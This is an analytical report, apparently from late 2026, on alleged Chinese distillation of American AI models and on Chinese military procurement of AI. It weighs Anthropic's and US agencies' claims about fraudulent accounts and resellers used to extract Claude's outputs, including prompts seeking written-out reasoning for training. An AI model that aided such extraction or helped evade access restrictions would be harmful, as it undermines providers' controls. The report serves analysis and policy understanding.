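Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) breaks down the 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and the model's response, that the company attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In a June letter reported by Reuters, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign between 22 April and 5 June, using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts (Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

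On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, followed with a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026) on Chinese distillation of American models. They named the same four companies and added Z.ai and the Shanghai developer StepFun.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|---|
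| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Took reasoning and specialist data for V3 and R1 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Used GPT-4o data for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 data for Kimi K3 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Took reasoning and coding data for M2 in late 2025 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Used Claude and GPT-5 to improve Qwen in late 2025 |
| StepFun | None published | Took coding and agent data for Step 4 in late 2025 and early 2026 |
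| Z.ai | None published | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's request data to the public profiles of senior staff. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a completed answer, which is useful for training a reasoning model and has few ordinary uses. Anthropic also says it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

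This is good evidence that people at these companies collected Claude's outputs for training, but it is one company's interpretation of its own logs. SCSP, a think tank that favours a tougher response, labels the counts in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic went further, writing that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American capabilities. It gave no measurement for this claim, which also supported its case for export controls.

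The volume of data helps show how much it could have contributed to training. Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS divides these among the three companies and compares each share with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 on worked examples. But the shares were very unequal, and DeepSeek made less than 1% of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, they contained about 1.4 billion to 3.6 billion tokens, fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for the R1 dataset.

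For MiniMax, the same comparison suggests a large effect. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, while distilling R1 took only about 4 billion. At Anthropic's usual price for Claude Sonnet, $15 per million output tokens, 100 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million. That is a small sum for data that could noticeably improve the later stages of training. But 100 billion tokens are far too few to replace the trillions used at the start of training.

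The three agencies drew a stronger conclusion than Anthropic, calling distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows that the companies valued the data, but the data may still have contributed only modestly to their models.

The agencies also say that DeepSeek used a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Their list cannot be right as published, because it includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and long after R1. DeepSeek could still have used GPT-4 or GPT-4o for R1, and newer models for later updates to V3. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and build on, so the agencies' lists do not separate forbidden distillation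 from permitted use.

In *DeepSeek Unmasked*, published in April 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. OpenAI supported this judgment in February 2026, when it told the committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In a later report, the committee concluded that China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without Western supply. That supply includes chipmaking equipment, imported memory and rented chips as well as distillation, so the conclusion is weak evidence of dependence on distillation alone.

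Finding 3 of the joint House report of November 2026 is broader still: "Much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner list the September advisory among the research they reviewed, so their finding is not fully independent of the advisory. They also received classified briefings, which may contain better evidence, but outsiders cannot check them.

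### The replies

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when US Commerce Department officials raised it in Chengdu in July 2026. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. After the September advisory, China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless", Osmonbekov reported. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

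The officials are right about the technique. Anthropic and OpenAI distil their own large models to make cheaper ones. Distillation is not itself illegal, though it can breach a contract. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic requires permission. As of June, US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation, according to an earlier article by Osmonbekov (2026). But in defending the technique, the officials do not address the more specific complaint that fake accounts and resellers hid who was using the service.

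The evidence that Beijing organised any of this is weak. The American agencies wrote only that the Chinese government "likely" knew about the campaigns. Reuters found Chinese documents that encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but none that instruct companies to distil American models.

American developers borrow too. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American companies building products on Chinese open models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* adds that Western developers train models on the outputs of Chinese ones, citing Inkling, from the American start-up Thinking Machines. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has pointed out that Anthropic trained its models on internet data without asking permission, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). These points bear on whether such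 borrowing is fair, but they don't show how much Chinese companies gained from American models.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side gave figures. Some Chinese researchers have warned against dependence on distillation. The Shanghai Jiao Tong team said that relying on it too much could stifle original work, and CNAS quotes Wang Xiang of Fudan University urging Chinese companies to "break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

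In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs but acknowledged that the web pages it used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A developer can therefore train a model on another model's answers without ever querying it, and cutting off accounts would not stop that.

### What Chinese developers worked out themselves

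DeepSeek has published many of the methods that make its models cheap, in enough detail for others to use them. One is multi-head latent attention, which it introduced with its V2 model in May 2024.

Attention is the part of a language model that relates each new token to the ones before it. To avoid repeating work, the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. It uses the key to calculate how relevant that token is and the value to add the token's contribution. A large model does this in many parallel "heads" in every layer, so in a long conversation the stored numbers can fill most of a chip's memory.

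DeepSeek's V3 has 128 attention heads, and each key and value contains 128 numbers. Ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128, or 32,768, numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores 576, about one fifty-seventh as many. Of these, 512 form a compressed list from which learned matrices can recover the keys and values for all the heads, and the other 64 record the token's position.

Few recent models use ordinary attention, so a factor of 57 overstates the advantage over competitors. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B already saved memory by letting attention heads share keys and values. It stores 516 kilobytes per token, while V3 stores 70, about a seventh as much. A 100,000-token document takes up about 52 gigabytes with Llama and 7 with V3. DeepSeek found that V2 stored 93% less data than its own earlier 67-billion-parameter model and had nearly six times the maximum output speed, though other changes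 in V2 contributed to the speed.

The method mainly saves compute when a model generates text, including during reinforcement learning, when the model generates huge numbers of attempts.

V3 also has a sparse architecture, meaning that it uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 37 billion of 671 billion. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with eight-bit numbers instead of the usual sixteen-bit ones, which halves the memory the numbers need and can double the speed. In its tests, this changed the training error by less than 0.25%. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese companies have since reduced the calculations in attention "by an order of magnitude" by concentrating on the most relevant tokens.

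R1 is also evidence of original work on reasoning. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without any worked examples. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71% during training. OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it. But DeepSeek knew from o1 that the approach could work, which probably saved it many failed experiments.

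None of this fully explains how Chinese companies keep up despite having so few chips. American companies can read the same papers, and a method that both sides adopt leaves the gap in effective compute unchanged. Google researchers had developed sparse models of this kind years earlier. Epoch AI concludes that efficient methods do not clearly favour companies with less compute, since many discoveries require large experiments. Distillation, by contrast, helps the follower much more than the leader.

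### Whether a company that distils can lead

Chinese companies that distil American models could still overtake them, because a student model can do somewhat better than the teacher whose answers it is trained on. Suppose the teacher solves a certain kind of problem 40% of the time. If the developer gives it each problem five times and the attempts are independent, at least one answer will be right for 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, of the problems. A student trained only on the correct answers may then solve more than 40% on its first try. A teacher's answers contain little help with problems the teacher cannot solve, but a student can also learn from several teachers with different strengths.

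More importantly, a company can keep improving a model after distilling. Reinforcement learning works better on a model that already solves some of the hard problems, so a company that first distills from someone else's model can get more out of its own research. Distilling also saves chips for that research. DeepSeek wrote in its R1 paper that distillation is effective and takes little compute, but that going beyond the existing frontier may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

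MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, according to Epoch AI. They would have little reason to do this if they only copied other models. Moonshot's K3 also overtook Fable 5, one of the models it allegedly learned from, in Arena's coding votes. The result is narrow, but it shows that a model can surpass one it learned from in at least one area.

Companies that rely entirely on distilling other companies' models face a delay, because they must wait for a model to come out, collect its answers and train on them. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long a new training run takes, and the leaders keep improving in the meantime. American companies can lengthen the delay by keeping their best models private. Distillation therefore shortens the delay but does not remove it, and a company that wants to lead has to find its own improvements.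 That takes a great deal of compute, which is the larger obstacle for Chinese companies.

### What would separate the explanations

The most direct experiment would be to train the same Chinese model twice, once with American outputs and once without. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores don't help much either. Chinese models do better on mathematics and coding than on abstract puzzles, but this could be because those skills are easier to distil from American models or because Chinese developers care more about them.

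The timing is some evidence against the strongest claims of dependence. By SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's chart, the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, and then grew to 9 by November 2025. Most of the distillation campaigns that the US agencies describe began in mid or late 2025, so Chinese models had closed most of the gap before most of these campaigns began. But earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed, and the gap also depends on when American companies release new models.

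The amount of data a Chinese lab distilled does not closely match how well its models perform. Anthropic attributed almost four times as many exchanges with Claude to MiniMax as to Moonshot, yet Moonshot's K2.6 had the highest score of any Chinese model on Epoch's index that spring. This comparison covers only the campaigns against Claude that Anthropic detected.

A teacher model's release date can also limit how much it could have contributed. Moonshot announced K3 five weeks after Fable 5 came out. That would be enough time to use Fable 5's answers to improve the last stage of K3's training, but it is very unlikely that Moonshot built a model of about 3 trillion parameters around them.

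Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, leaving Chinese companies without public access to it. By August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 produced working attacks almost as often as Mythos Preview, which suggests that Z.ai could develop the ability largely by itself. However, Fable 5, a public model of similar overall capability, had been available for about nine weeks, so Z.ai could have learned from it.

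A better test is whether the lag grows after American companies cut off access. The compute formula that allows for growth on both sides predicts a delay of 11 months for a developer with a tenth of the compute. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by two-thirds, the predicted delay falls to six months, close to the measured lags. Losing access completely would then add five or six months. If Chinese developers have kept up mainly through their own methods, the lag should grow by much less.

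Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the lag before and after access tightened. The gap in scores widened in November 2026 because Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models. Chinese companies were reportedly losing access to American models and chips at the time, but they had done most of the work on their autumn releases before the new restrictions.

Claude Fable 5.2 was released on 9 November, so with a lag of eight months, a Chinese model would match it around July 2027. If that happens despite effective restrictions on access, it will be hard to argue that Chinese progress depends mainly on distillation. A delay until the end of 2027 would fit that view better, though the loss of rented chips could account for about two months of the delay.

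## How the Chinese military buys AI and who wins the contracts

The PLA publicly advertises thousands of AI-related purchases, including some for space, cyber and psychological operations, partly because it wants bids from companies outside the traditional arms industry. These records are the best public evidence on whether China's leading AI developers supply its armed forces. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has published one study of the requests for proposals, which show what units wanted, and another of the award notices, which show which suppliers won.

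### From request to award

The Chinese military can begin a purchase with a procurement announcement, a disclosure of procurement intent, a request for quotations or an open tender. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) counts all of these as requests for proposals. One purchase can produce more than one of them, such as a disclosure of intent followed by an open tender.

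*软件开发服务采购项目需求参数公示* (2025) is a request for software from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT). The university wanted a teaching platform, a store of course materials and a system for collecting and analysing data. Bidders had to agree that the software would run on Chinese hardware and software, that the university would own all the source code, and that the data work could change during the project. The public request leaves out the detailed coding standards, which NUDT promised to give only to the winning bidder after it signed a secrecy agreement.

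Companies bid through the army's procurement website, 军队采购网. According to NUDT's *电子投标注意事项* (2025), a guide for companies, bidders need a digital certificate and must submit an encrypted electronic bid, with copies on three discs. Apart from a list of spare parts, a bid that mentions prices outside the price file is void. A representative who attends the bid opening must prove that the bidder has recently paid their social insurance for three months in a row, which makes it harder to send a stand-in.

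Many requests are open only to companies that have operated for at least three years. Probasco and colleagues cite requests for models from DeepSeek, founded in 2023, as evidence that some are open to newer companies, but an older company could supply a DeepSeek model and still meet the rule. More sensitive contracts also require permits. The permits a private company needs depend on how secret the contract is, according to a 2014 Chinese document that CSET translated as *Opinions on Measures to Accelerate the Absorption of Leading Private Enterprises*.

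After comparing the bids, the buyer or its agent publishes an award notice. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) found that these notices identify the product and the winner, and about three-quarters give the price. Most also name up to three bidders. The notices do not show whether the supplier delivered a working product or whether any unit used it.

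Some purchases never appear on the army's website. State-owned arms makers also buy from other companies, and one of them, NORINCO, runs tenders on its own platform. Its *交易规则* (trading rules) covers the process from the first document to the choice of winner and any complaints. An AI company that sold to such a firm as a subcontractor might not appear in the army's own records. The army also awards classified contracts and contracts that only invited companies may bid for. According to McFaul and colleagues, a company that does well on a public contract can gain access to this closed market.

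### Reading one award

WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, describes a large contract awarded by NUDT in *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The table shows the four facts that matter in an award notice and the Chinese labels that usually mark them.

| Field | Usual label | Entry | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 采购单位 | NUDT | That the product is for weapons work and not for teaching or other research |
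| Product | 项目名称 | A computing cluster with 474 nodes | That the cluster contains American chips |
| Price | 中标金额 | 395.99 million yuan, about $55 million | What the buyer finally paid |
| Supplier | 中标供应商 | Digital China | Who made the servers, chips or software |

A node is one server in the cluster, so the price averages about 835,000 yuan ($116,000) per server. The servers themselves may have cost less, because the total could include networking, storage and installation.

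The supplier field is the easiest to misread because the supplier may not have made the product. Digital China distributes technology, much of it made by other companies. If the army bought a system built around a language model in the same way, this field would name the integrator, and the model's developer might appear only in the product description or not at all.

The Chinese military sometimes rents computing power instead of buying equipment. The Joint Logistics Support Force, which supplies the rest of the PLA, awarded a 20-million-yuan contract for chip time to Paratera, a computing rental company. The chips stay in Paratera's data centre, and the military sends its work there. This was a framework contract, which usually sets terms for later orders, so the military may not have spent the full amount.

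### How CSET counted AI contracts

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used a list of Chinese keywords to find candidates, then classified each notice in two ways, by searching its title for a longer list of keywords and by asking OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini whether the purchase met their definition. When the two results differed, a person decided.

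The definition is broad. It excludes medical systems but includes hardware that "may incorporate or enable" AI, such as drones and specialised chips. It also covers collecting, processing or labelling data, and the title keywords include "data", "server" and "simulation". Many of the 2,857 contracts may therefore have little to do with AI models, and the total does not show how many involved near-frontier models.

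The 2,090 Chinese notices that list prices total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four American developers have a combined ceiling of $800 million. Comparing the two totals exaggerates the difference because the American figure is a maximum and the Chinese figure excludes secret contracts and those without listed prices.

Purchases are increasing. The army published 1,039 of these notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20%, though the study reports 16%. The value rose by 12.5%. The comparison leaves out January to April because the researchers were missing contracts from early 2023.

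### Whether state firms or private firms dominate

State-owned companies and defence-linked research institutions took 11 of the top 15 places by number of contracts. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), which makes radars, drones and command systems, won 90. The missile and spacecraft maker CASC and the arms maker NORINCO ranked next among state companies. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92 contracts, and seven universities with close ties to the defence industry won 114 between them.

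Yet most of the winners were companies that do not report state ownership, which McFaul and colleagues call nontraditional vendors. The researchers classified the 338 suppliers that had won at least two contracts.

| Share of the 338 suppliers' total | State-owned companies | Research institutions | Nontraditional vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 40 (12%) | 55 (16%) | 243 (72%) |
| Contracts | About 410 (26%) | 423 (26%) | 764 (48%) |
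| Published value | $242.9 million (63%) | $43.4 million (11%) | $100.8 million (26%) |
| Average published value | $747,340 | $161,438 | $170,048 |

(The figure of 410 comes from dividing the state companies' total by their average and allowing for the 21% of their contracts without prices.)

Private firms dominate Chinese military AI contracting by number of suppliers, but state firms dominate by value. Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US* stresses that state conglomerates and their institutes dominate contract value. Nontraditional vendors won more contracts than any other group, though just under half of the total. The results differ because the average state company won about ten contracts, compared with three for the average nontraditional vendor, and each was worth more than four times as much as a typical nontraditional vendor's contract.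 Research institutes inside the state companies took $132.9 million, more than all the nontraditional vendors together.

The table leaves out 1,222 suppliers that won only one contract each, which together account for roughly $148 million of the published total. If all of that went to nontraditional vendors, their total would rise to about $249 million, slightly more than the state companies' $242.9 million. A more realistic guess is that they received three-quarters of it, matching their share of suppliers with two to nine contracts, which would bring their total to about $212 million. State companies therefore probably still won more money across the whole sample, but by a smaller margin than the table shows.

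"Nontraditional" vendors can also have ties to the state. The drone maker Sichuan Tengden is in this group, although two regional governments invested heavily in it and its founder came from a state aircraft design institute. It sold the army's missile force a complete combat drone, the TB-001, while earlier sales of this kind had almost always been made by state companies. iFlytek Digital, the only nontraditional vendor with 20 or more contracts, was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, when a group of iFlytek executives took it over.

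Nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts for which the notices list them as bidders, and state companies won 63%. The researchers think this challenges the idea that state firms face little competition. The evidence is weak because a notice lists at most three bidders and the comparison covers only suppliers that had won at least twice. Both limits raise the success rates, and the second excludes small companies that bid often but never won.

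### What the contracts are worth

Most of the contracts with published prices were small. The examples below, all from McFaul and colleagues, illustrate what the army gets for the money.

| Supplier | Product | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering (part of CETC) | Information system for gathering and using big data | $5.1 million |
| The same institute | Support modules for a big-data application | $1.5 million |
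| Northwestern Polytechnical University | Design and checking of an algorithm | Almost $700,000 |
| PIESAT, a satellite-data company | Big-data analysis and AI system | $572,622 |
| PIESAT | Drone training simulator | $222,111 |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | Decision system combining people and machines | About $167,000 |

Contracts this small can pay for adapting an existing model or writing software around it, but not for developing a frontier model. The average contract with a nontraditional vendor was worth about 3% of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run alone.

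Small contracts can be useful to an army trying out many ideas. Many requests give the supplier only three to six months, and Probasco and colleagues think a lot of them are for prototypes. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises an article in which researchers argue that this pace will speed up learning even if individual systems fail. That is plausible, but nobody outside the army knows how many prototypes worked.

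### What the army asks for

Probasco and colleagues drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to translate them, read a large subset themselves and checked the translations of the relevant ones against the Chinese text.

| Function | Examples of what units requested |
|---|---|
| Decision support | Predicting how political events will develop; controlling more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles |
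| Targeting | Combining satellite, radar and video data to find and track objects; judging damage from drone pictures |
| Undersea sensing | Recognising submarines by their sound; predicting the layers of warm and cold water that affect sonar |
| Space | Calculating satellites' orbits and noticing when they change |
| Psychological operations | A library of faces and voices for making deepfakes; software to detect other people's deepfakes |
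| Surveillance | Recognising people who wear masks; storing data on five million faces |
| Communications and cyber | Finding and jamming satellite signals; luring intruders into decoy systems |
| Translation | Ukrainian documents; live English audio and video |

Some of these systems would be directly useful in a war over Taiwan, where the PLA would have to find American ships and submarines. Others are routine. One unit wanted more than 1,000 cameras and 250 drones for a security system, along with 130 pairs of translation glasses. The researchers also note that the PLA has a particular reason to want decision support, because it sees its officers' judgement as a weakness.

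Translated Chinese terms can make a request sound more aggressive than it is. 目标检测 can mean "target detection", but it is also the ordinary term for object detection, which means finding things such as cars or people in a picture. The researchers warn that some of the space requests may concern surveillance rather than attack.

Nobody has published a reliable count of how many requests concern language models. Probasco and colleagues chose not to count requests by technique because many combine several techniques and others give too little detail. Most of their examples involve sensing, combining data or supporting decisions, and older kinds of AI can do much of that work. But they chose to focus on those functions and largely left out drones, robots and chips, so their examples do not show how the army divides its spending.

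The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents in the six months to October 2025 that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. In 2023 and 2024, the army published about 2,250 AI-related requests every six months. If that rate continued, requests naming DeepSeek would make up only a few per cent of the total. The share for all language models is higher, since units also ask for other models or do not name one, but a large number of "AI-related" requests is not evidence of demand for frontier language models.

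### Requests for American chips

The evidence that the army wants American chips is strong. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick, reports hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100s for research on modeling electromagnetic and infrared signals. Another request, in July 2025, was for a server with Nvidia H20s. A year earlier, a unit had sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to offer Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.

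Some PLA units are willing to try American chips, although Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them. But 16 H100s would fill only two standard servers, enough to run a medium-sized model but far too few to train a frontier one. McFaul and Bresnick also found many documents that required Chinese technology, and they say they cannot tell from their data how widely the PLA uses American chips.

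WireScreen looked at more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them named a particular AI chip. Nvidia's A100 appeared in 177 and the H100 in 58. The US government began restricting sales of the A100 to China in October 2022, so some of those 177 records may describe purchases that were legal at the time.

The company's announcement says in its headline that the PLA "has been acquiring" these chips. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes the same records more carefully, reporting that military buyers "sought" specific models 540 times. WireScreen found failed tenders and suppliers that could not get the chips, so the 540 records cannot all be purchases. It also found completed awards, and cases in which units wanted Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands. A search limited to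 American server brands would miss those cases.

### Where readers of these records go wrong

The most common mistake is to treat a request as a delivery. It is also a mistake to infer from the two CSET datasets, which contain 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards, that about a third of requests succeeded. Several requests can belong to one purchase, the army does not publish every award, and some awards in the sample may stem from requests made before 2023.

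The public records omit secret purchases, so they understate how much AI the military buys and probably overstate the share of AI work that goes to private firms. The public requests are meant to attract new suppliers and include no major weapons systems, which the army has usually bought from state companies without open competition. The public evidence is also hard to check, because Probasco and colleagues do not cite individual requests and the ones they used are no longer online.

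Matching suppliers by name can count one company as several or confuse unrelated organisations. McFaul and colleagues first found 439 suppliers with at least two contracts, then 338 after they assigned subsidiaries to the parent companies named on their websites. Without that step, CETC would look like many medium-sized suppliers instead of one very large one. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which won 15 of the contracts in the study, is unrelated to Beijing Jiaotong University, which won seven. Xi'an Jiaotong University is a third institution, and Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* credits it with 82 successful bids since 2020. English names vary, so the safest method is to compare full Chinese legal names and government registration numbers.

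*Harnessed Lightning*, which CSET published in 2021, is still a useful account of the army's AI suppliers, but its nearly 350 contracts all date from 2020. The two newer datasets stop in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, so they cannot show how the army responded to it. The army has continued to publish requests since then, many of them mundane. NUDT's *技术要求* (2026), for example, is a request for a company to run the university's campus shops.

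## Which leading Chinese models the military uses, and whether their developers take part

Chinese military buyers named DeepSeek's models far more often than any other Chinese developer's in 2025. They have also asked for Alibaba's Qwen, Z.ai's GLM, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models. The military claim requires that the developers took part, but these requests do not show that, because nearly all of them could be met with open weights. The main public evidence that any developer took part is an anonymous American official's allegation about DeepSeek and a congressional finding about visits to Z.ai.

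### Degrees of involvement

The table lists the ways a developer can be connected with the army's use of its models, from weakest to strongest.

| Degree | What happens | What would prove it | Public cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | A military body runs open weights itself | A paper, patent or system record that names the model and shows it running | Research with DeepSeek, GLM and Llama |
| Integration | A contractor sells a system built on the weights | An award notice or company accounts naming the contractor, the model and the buyer | DeepSeek, through 100 Trust and TRS |
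| Support | The developer provides a service, advice or maintenance | A contract, invoice or service record showing that the developer knew who the customer was | Alleged for DeepSeek, with no document published |
| Custom work | The developer builds or trains a model to military order | A contract with specifications and a record of acceptance | None published for the eight leading developers |
| Shared organisation | The developer and the military share staff, a laboratory or ownership | A shareholder register, a laboratory agreement or a record of joint posts | Alibaba's 2015 venture with NORINCO, which concerned satellite positioning |

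Users can download and integrate the models without contacting the developer. American companies use Chinese models in the same way. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and both Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional investigators that they had never paid a Chinese model developer or signed a commercial agreement with one, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

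The scale measures how much the developer takes part, which can differ from how useful the model is to the army. A free download of a near-frontier model may be more useful than a small model built to order. Shared ownership can also have little to do with AI. Alibaba and the arms maker NORINCO founded the positioning company Qianxun together, but this isn't evidence that Alibaba supplies Qwen to the army.

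It is easier to tell whether a developer was involved in the military's use of its model when the model is closed. If a unit ran Alibaba's Qwen4-Max on an isolated military network, Alibaba would almost certainly have had to install it or license someone else to, unless the weights had been stolen. Military records will therefore be better evidence of developers' involvement if Chinese companies keep more of their flagship models closed.

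### The companies that install DeepSeek's models

The Jamestown Foundation found dozens of requests for DeepSeek-based tools among several hundred tenders that the PLA had posted over six months in 2025. Sunny Cheung, a fellow there, analysed the tenders and wrote up the results with Kai-shing Lau. Reuters, in a review carried by the Taipei Times, saw a dozen PLA tenders involving DeepSeek's models and only one that mentioned Qwen. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Cheung analysed.

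QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), a copy of an article by Charles Sun in *The Diplomat*, refers to "hundreds of DeepSeek-specific procurement tenders". However, Cheung read hundreds of tenders in total, and only dozens of them named DeepSeek.

Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts that Cheung and Lau found. The best documented of these companies is Shanxi 100 Trust, which has 266 employees and is allowed to work on classified projects. It has defence contracts worth tens of millions of yuan with the PLA and with bodies such as the missile maker CASC, all for AI hardware. The company builds its systems mainly on Huawei processors. A "DeepSeek contract" may therefore be largely a purchase of servers that can run the model, and 100 Trust needed nothing from DeepSeek beyond its published weights.

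On 8 February 2026, the procurement department of the PLA's Cyberspace Force banned 100 Trust from all military purchasing for a year because it had submitted false materials in a bid. Sun takes the ban as evidence of a gap between the AI the PLA wants and what suppliers can deliver. One company's false paperwork is weak evidence for that general conclusion, but it is a good reason not to treat a contract award as proof of a working system.

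Another integrator, TRS, built a model for open-source intelligence on top of a DeepSeek model, according to Haver (2025) in *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future. Open-source intelligence is drawn from public material such as news and social media. TRS's annual report for 2024 lists the PLA's National Defense University, NUDT and several defence departments among its customers.

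TRS's whole open-source intelligence business brought in 25 million yuan ($3.4 million) that year and gained 90 defence customers. Even if those 90 had provided all the revenue, they would have paid only about 280,000 yuan ($38,000) each on average. Contractors have an incentive to exaggerate, as Haver warns, but false statements in an annual report carry legal risks, so the report is better evidence than a sales brochure.

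The most publicised product is the P60, a military vehicle from the state arms maker NORINCO that can perform combat-support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour. Reuters described it as powered by DeepSeek. NORINCO unveiled it in February 2025, within weeks of R1's release, so its engineers probably added a DeepSeek model to a vehicle they had already largely designed. Neither company answered Reuters' questions, so it is unclear whether the model helps to drive the vehicle or does something simpler, such as interpreting orders. The P60 is evidence that NORINCO used DeepSeek's model, but not that DeepSeek helped.

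### The allegation that DeepSeek helped directly

In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue. The official said the support included technology services to PLA research institutions, not only open access to the models, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. If true, this would count as support on the scale above. But the official spoke anonymously, and the article doesn't identify any institution or contract.

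The official also said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry. Haver published the same figure that month but warned that it counted some documents more than once. The official may have used Haver's count or a similar search. These references do not corroborate the more serious part of the allegation, that DeepSeek itself provided services.

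Reuters could not verify the procurement data. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about privacy and chips in June, or about military use in October. By October, the State Department was repeating the allegation on the record in almost the same words. American officials may have intelligence that would never appear in a tender, so the allegation deserves some weight. But until they publish a document or at least name an institute, outsiders can only treat it as a claim by a government with a stake in the matter.

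The Chinese military's use of a model is a poor test of whether the companies that worked on it collaborated with the military. *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) describes a January 2026 letter from Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China. Moolenaar wrote that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that the military later used. By that test, Nvidia would also count as a collaborator.

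### Z.ai and the Cyberspace Force

The strongest public allegation of contact between a leading developer and a military unit concerns Z.ai, which most official documents call Zhipu. The allegation appears in Annex A of the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the study of Chinese models in American products that two House committees published in November. The annex covers Z.ai and the PLA Cyberspace Force and appears to be less than a page long, based on the contents list published by the House Homeland Security Committee.

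According to IANS, the committees reported that people associated with the force's 1st Bureau had visited Z.ai's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees understood the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. American intelligence agencies use "moderate confidence" for information that is credible and plausible but not corroborated well enough for a firmer judgement.

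The committees did not say what the visitors discussed. The visitors might have been seeking technical support or commissioning a model, but they might also have been comparing products, recruiting staff or carrying out a security inspection. The date is suggestive because Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, after training it to find and exploit security flaws. A cyber espionage unit could have helped with such a model, or become interested in it after the announcement. The visits are evidence of contact but not of support. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may have seen more than they published.

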